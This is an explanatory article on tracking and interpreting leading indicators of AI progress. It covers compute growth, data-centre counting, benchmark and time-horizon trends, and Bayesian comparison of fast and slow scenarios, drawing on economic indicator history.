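# Leading indicators of AI progress: how to track them and how well they forecast

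## What is a leading indicator of AI progress?

A leading indicator is a measurable quantity that tends to change before the outcome it is used to forecast. In artificial intelligence (AI), that outcome may be what the most capable systems can do, or how much they change the economy. Candidate indicators include how much money companies put into data centres, how much computation they use to train a model, and how quickly researchers find cheaper ways to train. Analysts follow these quantities because they should change before the outcome does and because they can be counted, whereas general intelligence has no agreed unit. Economists developed the method in the 1930s to detect the beginning and end of recessions.

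### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

In December 1937, when the US economy was contracting sharply, a public agency asked the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a non-profit institute, which statistics were most likely to show that the contraction would soon end (Moore, *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals and Recessions*, 1961). Mitchell and Burns answered in May 1938 with *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*. Because a revival spreads through the economy over a year or more, they first gave each past revival a "reference date", the month around which the upturns in production, employment, prices and other activities clustered. They then measured how many months before or after that date each of 487 statistical series had turned.

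A leading indicator is a series that usually turns before the reference date. A coincident indicator turns at about the same time, and a lagging indicator turns afterwards. In Moore's charts for 1919 to 1938, contracts for residential building tended to turn ahead of general business, industrial production turned with it, and deliveries of railway locomotives turned after it. This order makes sense because builders sign contracts before they pour concrete, and a railway has little reason to buy locomotives until freight picks up.

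Mitchell and Burns also described their ideal indicator. It would cover at least half a century, lead every turn by the same interval (three months, or better six), move smoothly enough that each change of direction meant something, swing widely enough to notice, and be related to business activity in a way that gave reason to expect the pattern to last. No series met all five conditions. They kept 71 that had been "tolerably consistent" and warned that every long series that usually led had sometimes lagged. They therefore advised watching many series from different parts of the economy and never judging by one or a few. They regarded the list as a "registering device" for interpreting current conditions, not as a forecasting machine.

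Moore tested a shortlist of 21 of these series on two turns that came after the data used to select them, the peak of May 1937 and the trough of June 1938. The group did reasonably well, and every series had a peak and a trough that matched these turns. Individual series were less reliable. Eight had also contracted in 1933–35, when there was no general recession. Industrial share prices had turned an average of eight months before earlier revivals, but the timing ranged from eighteen months before to one month after. In 1938 they turned only two months before the revival, so an investor who relied on the average would have expected it six months too late.

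### The Leading Economic Index: one success and one false signal

The best-known descendant of this work is the Leading Economic Index. The Conference Board, a US business research group, computes it each month from ten data series, including building permits, hours worked in manufacturing, consumers' expectations and new orders for capital goods.

The index correctly signaled the 2007–09 recession. It began to fall in April 2007, according to the investment newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes (2024). That was eight months before the business cycle peaked in December, by the NBER's dating. The eight-month lead slightly overstates how much warning the index gave, because an observer in May 2007 had seen only one monthly decline and could not know that it was the first of twenty-four.

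The false signal came fifteen years later. After a record high in December 2021, the index fell every month from March 2022 to January 2024. In December 2022, Ozyildirim's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (2022) gave the Conference Board's projection that a recession would begin around the end of that year or early in 2023. A month later, The Conference Board (2023) reported that the index had fallen 4.2% in six months and repeated the warning. By July 2023 the Board was forecasting a recession from the third quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, according to GlobeSt's *Are recession leading indicators right* (2023). No recession began in either period. In January 2024 the Board's coincident index, which tracks current activity, rose to a record. The Board then withdrew the signal, as Reuters' *Leading economic index no longer signals US recession* (2024) reported,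 although the leading index had just fallen for the 23rd month in a row and was 13.3% below its peak (Haver Analytics, *U.S. Leading Economic Index Edges Up in February*, 2024).

So declines of 24 and 23 months had opposite outcomes. The level of the index is also a weak guide to the economy's direction. It stood at 99.3 in October 2026, lower than in January 2024, yet the Conference Board expected the US economy to grow by 2.3% over the year, according to Boursorama's *USA : les indicateurs avancés du Conference Board en repli en octobre* (2026).

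Haver Analytics' *Composite Index Of Leading Indicators* (2023) mentions studies in which nearly half of the peaks predicted by composite indexes were false signals. The figure is second-hand, but Haver's explanation is plausible: the group of indicators that predicted one cycle may not work in the next. To its credit, the Conference Board attached dates to its forecast, without which no one could show that its warning was false.

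### The chain from money to economic effect

AI progress has no official reference dates, but the order of the steps in producing and using AI suggests which quantities should lead which. Companies commit money, which pays for chips and the data centres that house them. The chips run the calculations that train a model. People and firms then use the model, and if they use it enough, the effect appears in output, productivity and employment.

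| Link | What analysts count | What it should lead |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Capital spending, investment rounds | Chips and data centres |
| Chips | Chips installed, electrical power of data centres | Training compute |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations per training run | Capability of models |
| Models | Benchmark scores | Use |
| Use | Users, revenue, share of firms adopting | Economic effect |
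| Economic effect | Output, productivity, employment | – |

Two of these measures need explaining. Analysts count training compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Imagine a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second: running at full speed for 30 days it would complete about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips would complete 2.6 × 10^25. (The speed of a chip is a rate, FLOP per second, and writers often abbreviate the rate and the total in confusingly similar ways.)

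A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known solutions. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which means the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores.

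Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the outcome it is compared with. Benchmark scores roughly coincide with capability but lead economic effects. Revenue lags the capability that customers pay for and leads productivity statistics. Revenue also helps finance the next round of data centres, which can in turn increase revenue, so a rise in both revenue and spending does not show which one drives the other.

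The time between links also varies, most of all near the end of the chain. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when society measurably changes. Productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Neither case gives a safe estimate of how soon AI will affect productivity, since gaining many users is only an early step towards that effect.

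The earlier steps in the chain are also only loosely linked. A company can use its chips to serve customers instead of training models. It can also improve a model after the initial training, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that a growing share of recent gains comes from such techniques, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Training compute alone therefore misses part of what drives capability, and Mitchell and Burns argued for watching many series at once for the same reason.

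One limit of the analogy with business cycles is that economies repeatedly expand and contract, while the main inputs to AI have grown more or less steadily for about a decade. The event to look for in AI is therefore a change in the growth rate. The NBER's longest series covered 21 revivals, but nobody has yet observed how today's AI indicators behave before a prolonged slowdown.

### Effective compute

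Three of the inputs combine into a single quantity:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending here means the money spent on training computation. Multiplying it by the number of operations a dollar buys gives training compute in FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute researchers need to reach a fixed level of performance than they needed at a reference date. If they need a third of the compute they needed a year ago, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is therefore the compute that the same result would have required with the methods of the reference date.

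The three terms multiply, so their yearly growth factors do too. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that investment grows about 2.5x a year, compute per dollar 1.5x and algorithmic efficiency 3x. The product is 11.25x, which the report rounds down to 10x.

Suppose that training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x. The 5x already includes growth in both spending and operations per dollar, so effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15x a year. A developer who trains a model with 10^25 FLOP today would use 5 × 10^25 FLOP next year, and with better methods that run would match one of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP using today's methods. Over two years, effective compute would grow 225x.

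Errors multiply in the same way. Estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency differ, and Genewein and colleagues cite one of about 6x a year. Using 6x instead of 3x raises the result in the example from 15x to 30x a year, and after three years the two projections differ by a factor of eight.

Tracking the factors separately is also useful. If investment stopped growing while the other two DeepMind figures stayed the same, effective compute would still grow 4.5x a year (1.5 × 3). An analyst who tracked only the total would see a slowdown without knowing whether money, hardware or research had caused it.

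The identity is true by definition, so it cannot show that more effective compute yields more capable systems. That requires empirical evidence, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability will grow linearly or exponentially as effective compute rises.

### From growth factor to doubling time

Some analysts report growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

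doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. To go the other way, raise 2 to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. A quantity that doubles every four months grows by 2^3, or 8x, in a year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1.5x | 20.5 months |
| 2.5x | 9.1 months |
| 3x | 7.6 months |
| 5x | 5.2 months |
| 10x | 3.6 months |
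| 15x | 3.1 months |

When growth factors combine, the numbers of doublings per year add, but the doubling times neither add nor multiply. Growth of 5x a year is 2.32 doublings and 3x is 1.58, which together make 3.91 doublings a year, or one every 3.1 months.

A quantity that grows by a constant factor appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same number. Trend extrapolation means fitting such a line to past readings and extending it. Genewein and colleagues do this when they calculate that another decade of growth at 10x a year would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Such extrapolations depend on the assumption that whatever produced the past growth will continue.

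### Date forecasts and continuous monitoring

A date forecast is a single estimate of when something will happen. Sarma and colleagues collect several for human-level AI, in a text that language models drafted and human researchers checked. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060. In a survey one year later, it was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for general AI, as the platform defines it, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

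Someone deciding today whether to start a fifteen-year project needs some view of what the world will look like when it ends. A date with a probability attached provides one that others can dispute and later score. But the date depends on assumptions about money, hardware, research and the definition of the target. When it moves by thirteen years, readers can't tell from the date alone which assumption changed.

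Continuous monitoring means tracking several indicators and revising the assessment as new data arrive. It suits decisions that people can adjust along the way, and it helps them notice early which of several courses AI is following. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, and the inputs should look different in each case. Sarma and colleagues compare monitoring to quantitative finance, which also uses frequent readings and many imperfect signals. The two methods can inform each other, since a forecaster can recompute a date whenever a growth rate changes.

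Monitoring does little to help an organisation that has not decided in advance what would change its plans. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend setting explicit triggers, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. They argue that either event should make planners revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios.

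## Why can indicators tell scenarios apart when date forecasts fail?

To forecast a date, a forecaster has to assume a growth rate that holds until the target is reached, so a small error in the rate makes the date more wrong with every doubling. Comparing scenarios is easier because it only requires judging which of a few growth rates fits the indicator readings so far.

### How a small change in growth moves the date

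Take the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Suppose the best model stands at 16 hours and a forecaster wants to know when one will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. The horizon must grow 125-fold, which is almost exactly seven doublings, and

months to target = doubling time in months × log₂ (target ÷ current value)

| Doubling time | Months until 2,000 hours | Horizon after one year |
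|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 28 | 128 hours |
| 170 days | 39 | 71 hours |
| 7 months | 49 | 53 hours |

Each extra month in the doubling time delays the date by seven months. A target of 500 hours needs two fewer doublings, which brings the date forward by eight months at the fastest rate and fourteen at the slowest. The middle row uses the rate from Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which projected doublings about every 170 days and therefore a two-week horizon around the start of 2028.

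The last column shows that a reading after twelve months can already help tell the paths apart. The fastest is then 2.4 times as high as the slowest, although both are still far from the target. Someone with only the two dates would have to wait 28 months to learn that the earlier one was wrong. The comparison needs a test that works at these task lengths, but METR, the research group that measures time horizons, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks give unreliable values above 16 hours.

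Published dates have swung widely. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as people, shortened in late 2024 and early 2025, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Forecasts lengthened again in the second half of 2025, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly expected AI to begin improving itself explosively. By this account, AI became a little more useful every month over the same period. Forecasters should revise their dates when new evidence arrives, and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, stressed an earlier promise to revise in both directions. But a planner who followed the prevailing date would have changed course three times in about eighteen months.

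Experts who argue at length don't necessarily converge on a date either. In *AI Timelines* (2023), Cotra's median forecast for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was 13 years away, Kokotajlo's was 4 and Erdil's was 40. Kokotajlo proposed describing a scenario in which AGI came very soon and having the others say which events in it would change their minds most. That turns a dispute about dates into a list of signposts, which are observations that people name in advance as evidence for one scenario over another.

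### What a single reading can show

To revise a view using Bayes' rule, a forecaster starts with a probability for each scenario, called the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the new reading would be if that scenario were true. The forecaster then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 100%.

Imagine an index of AI capability that rises 5 points a year if progress slows, 15 if it continues at its recent rate and 30 if it accelerates. An analyst gives each scenario a prior of one third. The measured rise differs from the true one by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 6 points, so the likelihood of a reading is proportional to

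exp( −(measured rise − expected rise)² ÷ (2 × 6²) )

After a year the index has risen 17 points.

| Scenario | Expected rise | Distance from 17 | Relative likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 5 | 12 | 0.135 | 11.5% |
| Continues | 15 | 2 | 0.946 | 80.4% |
| Accelerates | 30 | 13 | 0.096 | 8.1% |

A likelihood ratio is one likelihood divided by another, and it measures how many times more probable the reading is under one scenario than under the other. For "continues" over "slows", the ratio is 0.946 ÷ 0.135, or about 7. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A sceptic who began with 60% on "slows", 30% on "continues" and 10% on "accelerates" would end with about 22%, 76% and 3%. People with very different priors can therefore agree on how much a reading should change their odds.

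Suppose the analyst checks the index after only three months, when it has risen 4.25 points at the same pace. The three scenarios imply rises of 1.25, 3.75 and 7.5 points by then, so an error of 6 points is too large to tell them apart.

| Time observed | Measured rise | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.25 | 32.2% | 36.3% | 31.5% |
| 6 months | 8.5 | 28.2% | 45.9% | 25.9% |
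| 12 months | 17 | 11.5% | 80.4% | 8.1% |
| 24 months | 34 | under 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The measurement error stays the same size while the gaps between the scenarios widen, so evidence accumulates slowly at first and then fast. An analyst who changes plans after one quarter is mostly responding to noise, but waiting for near-certainty can leave little time to act. If the time horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours, it would reach 1,024 hours after two years, one doubling short of the target. The analyst would by then be nearly certain which scenario was unfolding, but would have only about four months before the horizon reached the target.

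The same arithmetic explains why some disputes among experts are hard to settle. Cotra gave Kokotajlo's scenario a probability of about 25%, against his 50%. She remarked that it is easy to find enough evidence somewhere to account for a difference that size, but hard to argue about whether the evidence is real. In odds, 25% is 1 to 3 and 50% is 1 to 1, so a single observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 would close the gap, and the one-year reading above is more than twice as strong as that.

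### Evidence that fits every scenario

A reading is more worth collecting the more its likelihood differs between scenarios. Heuer (1999) calls this property diagnosticity in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts. In his example, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because so many illnesses cause fever.

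In Heuer's method, an analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then works along each row. For each cell, the analyst asks how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. If the answers along a row are about equal, the analyst deletes the row. Most people instead pick a favourite hypothesis and collect evidence that agrees with it, though much of that evidence agrees equally well with rival hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues (2019) describe the method as a guard against this confirmation bias. Heuer claims only that it improves the odds of a right answer, since the entries still depend on fallible judgement.

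In his worked example, which uses invented evidence, an analyst assesses whether Iraq will retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein that he will not retaliate has no diagnostic value, because he might say this whether or not he planned to attack. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are more likely if an attack is coming. A chief executive's claim that AGI is near resembles Saddam's statement, because a company raising money has reason to make it whether AI progress is slow or fast.

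The absence of an expected event can be stronger evidence than its occurrence. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of some model setting a new record on a major benchmark in a given year is 95% if progress is slow and 99% if it is fast. A record then favours fast progress by a likelihood ratio of only 1.04, while a year without one favours slow progress by a ratio of 5 (5% ÷ 1%). Headlines report the records, so an analyst who relies on news will see a lot of evidence that does almost nothing to distinguish the two scenarios.

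A missing indicator is evidence against a scenario only if observers could expect to see it in that scenario. Before India's 1998 nuclear tests, US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer points out that there would also have been nothing to report if the government was hiding its preparations. The same problem applies to the use of AI inside the companies that develop it. If outsiders would hear little whether or not anything was happening, then hearing little is only weak evidence that nothing is.

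### Signposts for fast and slow progress

Several writers have tried to name indicators of AI progress. In early 2025 Steve Newman, who writes about AI, described the slowest and fastest courses he could defend, then looked for observable differences between them. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. On his slow path, AI has changed many jobs by 2035 but has not transformed the world. Even on his fast path, he had difficulty imagining AGI before the end of 2028.

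| What to watch | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Gains spread to tasks without clear right answers | Gains stay in mathematics, code and other checkable tasks |
| Agents (AI that pursues a goal over many steps) | Work for hours in open settings such as the internet, with longer tasks to follow | Lose track of the plan and fall for scams |
| Adoption | Spreads beyond enthusiasts because AI adapts to the job | Uneven, as people carve out pieces of work for AI |
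| Larger models | At least one brings a broad advance like that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Modest gains |
| Spending on data centres | Keeps growing geometrically | May pull back for a time |
| New techniques | One breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models | One every few years |

On the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of these points in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. He would take slow and unreliable progress on several as strong evidence that AGI was not close. He thought the most important question was how much AI accelerates AI research, but he left it off the public list because outsiders might not be able to see the answer.

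Some rows of the list distinguish the fast path from the slow one better than others. Newman counted clearly superhuman scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as evidence for the fast path, but his slow path also has reasoning models achieving ever more impressive scores on it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on the hardest tier, a result that favoured the fast path only modestly. Slow adoption is also ambiguous, because regulation and inertia can hold AI back in most industries while the technology advances quickly. Newman would therefore count slow adoption as evidence of slow progress only if AI's own inflexibility were the cause.

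The row on agents separates the two paths better, and its readings have shifted. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop", but two months later he described them as alien tools that were shaking his profession. Rob Wiblin, who recounts this in a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reviewed the evidence for acceleration and found it impressive but less decisive than it first appears, partly because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. Newman's two paths differ most on those tasks.

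*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025) takes a different approach to finding signposts. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, because AI must learn many tasks inside real organisations, where data arrive slowly and mistakes have serious consequences. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, worries that companies could train a very general system almost entirely on simulations and internal use, and that its effects would then arrive suddenly. Narayanan argues that yes-or-no forecasting questions are too narrow to test such views. He proposes "to predict at the level of worldviews" by deriving a set of indicators from each view, gathering the data, and letting people judge which view fits better.

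The two then name observations that would matter:

- Skills that an AI learned in games or simulations carry over to messy tasks such as booking flights. Narayanan says this would count heavily against his speed limit.
- A small team builds an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He would find that very convincing, since he expects costs to fall.
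- A general personal assistant works well enough by 2025 or 2026 that people want to use it. This would significantly change his view.
- AI companies let their own systems lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums. He calls this very strong evidence, though outsiders would need much more access to see it.

Nearly all of these would move Narayanan towards Cotra. The exchange is less clear about how long they must fail to appear before Cotra should move towards Narayanan, so the list can confirm fast progress more easily than slow progress. Newman had also proposed tracking the share of live software problems on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, that AI solves instead of people. Cotra argues that this indicator would mislead. Once AI can solve a kind of problem, programmers will use it on every problem of that kind, and those left over will be the ones AI can't solve.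 The share could therefore stay flat while AI improved rapidly.

Signposts also require agreement about what to count. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026) discusses AI that could maintain and expand its own chips, power plants and factories if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra asks whether one should extrapolate if output doubled annually. Lee accepts that production of a finished design follows predictable curves, but he thinks today's robots aren't finished because they lack capable hands and break down too often. He recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier, and that nobody could predict how long 99.99% would take. Lee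 therefore sees almost no relevance in production figures that Cotra treats as an early trend. A better signpost for this dispute would be how long a robot works between repairs, because Lee's argument depends directly on it.

What companies do can also be an indicator. Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* notes that AI companies pay a chain of suppliers to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a company that expected such learning in two years might still pay for Excel skills that it could sell now.

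Other groups derive their scenarios from explicit drivers. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, listed 25 factors that could alter major decisions about AI, then narrowed them to nine. Each is defined precisely enough to check whether it is true or false. "Automated AI R&D", for example, is true if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. Nine such drivers allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each, along with the assumptions behind them, which a reader can check separately. In "Plateau", for instance, high-quality training data run out, agents keep failing at long tasks, adoption is gradual and private funding dries up.

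Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is improbable. Specific scenarios are usually better for monitoring. If a scenario is vague enough to fit any indicator reading, no reading can count against it, because none will be much less likely under that scenario than under its rivals.

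### Scenarios that start alike

Indicators can't tell two scenarios apart until the scenarios diverge. The two endings of CFG's "Plateau" share every event until mid-2027, when a fictional company finishes a training run five times larger than any before. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, and investment collapses. In the other, it works reliably for long periods, and a rival's freely available version soon contributes to a wave of cybercrime. Any observation made before that run ends is equally likely under both endings, which means a likelihood ratio of 1.

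Gradual changes in pace cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose the time horizon starts at 16 hours with a four-month doubling time, and each doubling then takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 21 months instead of 28. After one year, however, it would be about 169 hours instead of 128, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. It is much easier to tell a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one using early readings than to tell whether the doubling time is shrinking.

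Heuer advises analysts to consider merging two hypotheses when little or no evidence distinguishes them. An analyst can treat the two endings of "Plateau" as one scenario until 2027, choose plans that are acceptable in both, and write down what will distinguish them. Here that is how well the next much larger model performs on long tasks, which outsiders could test soon after its release. Merging the endings preserves the method, but some warnings will give little notice.

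### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose capital spending, chip orders and planned data-centre power all rise, and each rise has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of acceleration. If the three were independent, the combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which would raise the probability of acceleration from 50% to 96%. But if one large building programme caused all three, as it could, the second and third readings would add almost no evidence. The combined ratio would stay near 3, and the probability would rise only to about 75%.

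CFG tried to avoid such overlap by choosing drivers that were as causally independent as possible. It left out job losses, for instance, because they depend largely on the autonomy of AI systems, which was already a driver. Some drivers are still linked, since CFG ruled out an escalating AI race between the United States and China unless AI research was automated. Analysts can account for this overlap by grouping indicators by common cause and giving each group one likelihood ratio. Within a group, they ask how surprising the second reading would be to someone who had already seen the first. Extra indicators in a group still help to expose a faulty measurement, but they should rarely add much confidence about the scenario.

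### Likelihoods chosen after the reading

Analysts who already know the result can nearly always find a reason why their favourite scenario implied it, and their memory of what they predicted does little to prevent this. In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo described a scenario in numbered stages, and another participant said that seeing stage four would raise his probability of superintelligent AI within a few years from 6% to 30%. When the two discussed it again more than two years later, neither could say clearly whether the world had reached stage four. They decided it was at stage three in some ways and stage four in others. The participant who had given the 30% estimate could no longer remember what he had taken stage four to mean.

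The best protection is to write down the definition and the likelihoods before the data arrive. Heuer makes this the last step of his method, because a stated expectation is harder to explain away. It helps to state the expectation as a number. In the same dialogue, Erdil said that in his median world, individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year after ten years, in an industry that was valuable but did not transform the economy. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Annualized revenue is scaled up from a recent period and can differ from a full year's revenue, but that difference is too small to explain reaching this level seven years early. The figure is clear evidence against the pace Erdil expected, but much weaker evidence against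 his view that AI companies could earn such sums without transforming the economy.

An analyst can invent poor likelihoods as easily before a result as after it. Writing likelihoods down beforehand lets others dispute them before anyone knows whose view the result will support, and score them later.

### A course that nobody described

The probabilities in Bayes' rule add up to 100% across the listed scenarios, even if all of them are wrong. If the invented index rose 50 points in a year, the reading would be 20 points, more than three standard deviations, above what "accelerates" implies. With equal priors, "accelerates" would still get a probability above 99.99%, because the other two scenarios fit even worse.

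A set of scenarios can leave out possibilities by design. CFG left out worlds in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team considered such worlds plausible but less relevant to policy, and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Analysts can also leave out possibilities because they fail to imagine them. Heuer notes from psychological research that people are poor at listing all the possibilities. He recommends that analysts with different backgrounds draw up the list together, and that they keep a hypothesis until evidence counts against it, even if nothing yet supports it.

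Another safeguard is to include an explicit scenario for "something else". Suppose the analyst gives it a prior of 10%, divides the rest equally among the other three scenarios, and treats every rise from −20 to 80 points as equally likely under it. After a reading of 17, its probability falls to about 4%, because "continues" fits that reading so well. After a reading of 50, it rises to about 93%. These figures depend on the range the analyst chose, and "something else" can't be used to plan what to do next. A rise in its probability is useful as a sign that the analyst should stop updating the old scenarios and write new ones.

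## How is the growth of computing power tracked?

Analysts estimate how many operations a developer used to train a particular model, and they count the chips and data centres that could do such work. Since about 2025, counting chips and data centres has been more informative, because developers publish little about their training runs and use most of their research compute for other things.

### Estimating the compute behind one model

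If a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training data, an analyst can count the operations directly. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in total:

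training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Dense models use every parameter for every token, but many recent models use only some for each token, and only those active parameters count in the calculation. Using the total for a model that activates a tenth of its parameters would overstate its compute tenfold.

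The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest mostly because they wait for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The run takes

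10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Outsiders usually have to guess at least some of these inputs, so an error of about twofold is normal for an estimate from hardware. If the number of chips, the utilisation and the duration could each be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, independent errors would typically combine to a factor of about 1.8. If all three were wrong in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 2.7.

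Epoch AI, a research non-profit that maintains public databases on AI, estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4x to 6x). At that rate, a twofold error in a model's estimated compute equals about five months of growth. An error of that size hardly affects a trend over several years, but it can reverse the order of two models from the same year.

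### From chip production to released model

Before a large training run can start, manufacturers have to produce processors and memory, and a builder has to find a site, obtain permits and secure power. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. The processors themselves did not limit supply, so an analyst looking for early warning that year would have learned more from the expansion of memory and packaging plants than from processor output.

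Announced sites are a poor guide to what companies will build. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reported that the giant data centres announced in 2025 would demand twice as much power as those announced in 2024. Uptime expected companies to build only half of the proposals above 100 megawatts (MW), and only half of those to reach their planned capacity, so it concluded that about 25% of the planned power would be actively used. That looks slightly too low, because a site that falls short of its plan still uses some power, but even with a generous correction, the total would be far below what was announced.

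The evidence improves once construction begins. Sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI finds that builders can complete even gigawatt-scale (1,000 MW) sites in two years or less. Some companies generate power on site so they can open before the grid connection is ready.

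Chips arrive towards the end of construction and go into use weeks or months after delivery. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes one quarter between the sale of a chip and its use. A training run of 100 days, as in the example above, then adds about three months. A model trained on the finished site could therefore appear roughly one and a half to four years after builders clear the land. The last part of that interval is the hardest to estimate, because developers seldom announce when a run begins or how long they will test the model before releasing it.

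Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a September 2025 piece for Epoch AI that compute scaling will slow down because lead times are increasing. If they are right, the time from construction to operation is an indicator worth following, because it should lengthen before growth in training compute slows.

### Counting data centres from above

Epoch AI's data-centre database combines satellite images, permits and company statements. Its researchers learn of sites from news reports, social media or other databases, and sometimes spot one next to a site they already know. They look for three features that set AI data centres apart from warehouses: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free low-resolution images, taken frequently, show when builders clear land and finish roofs. Sharper commercial images let the researchers count the fans on each cooling unit.

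The fans matter because the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the chips can draw:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power used by the computing equipment alone, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

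Permits are most useful for buildings that don't exist yet. US data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the generators' number and size. Builders often size the generators to cover the site's peak load, though this is less and less true of the largest sites. For Stargate Abilene, a Texas data centre that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, the researchers had six estimates of power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

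From power they infer the number of chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

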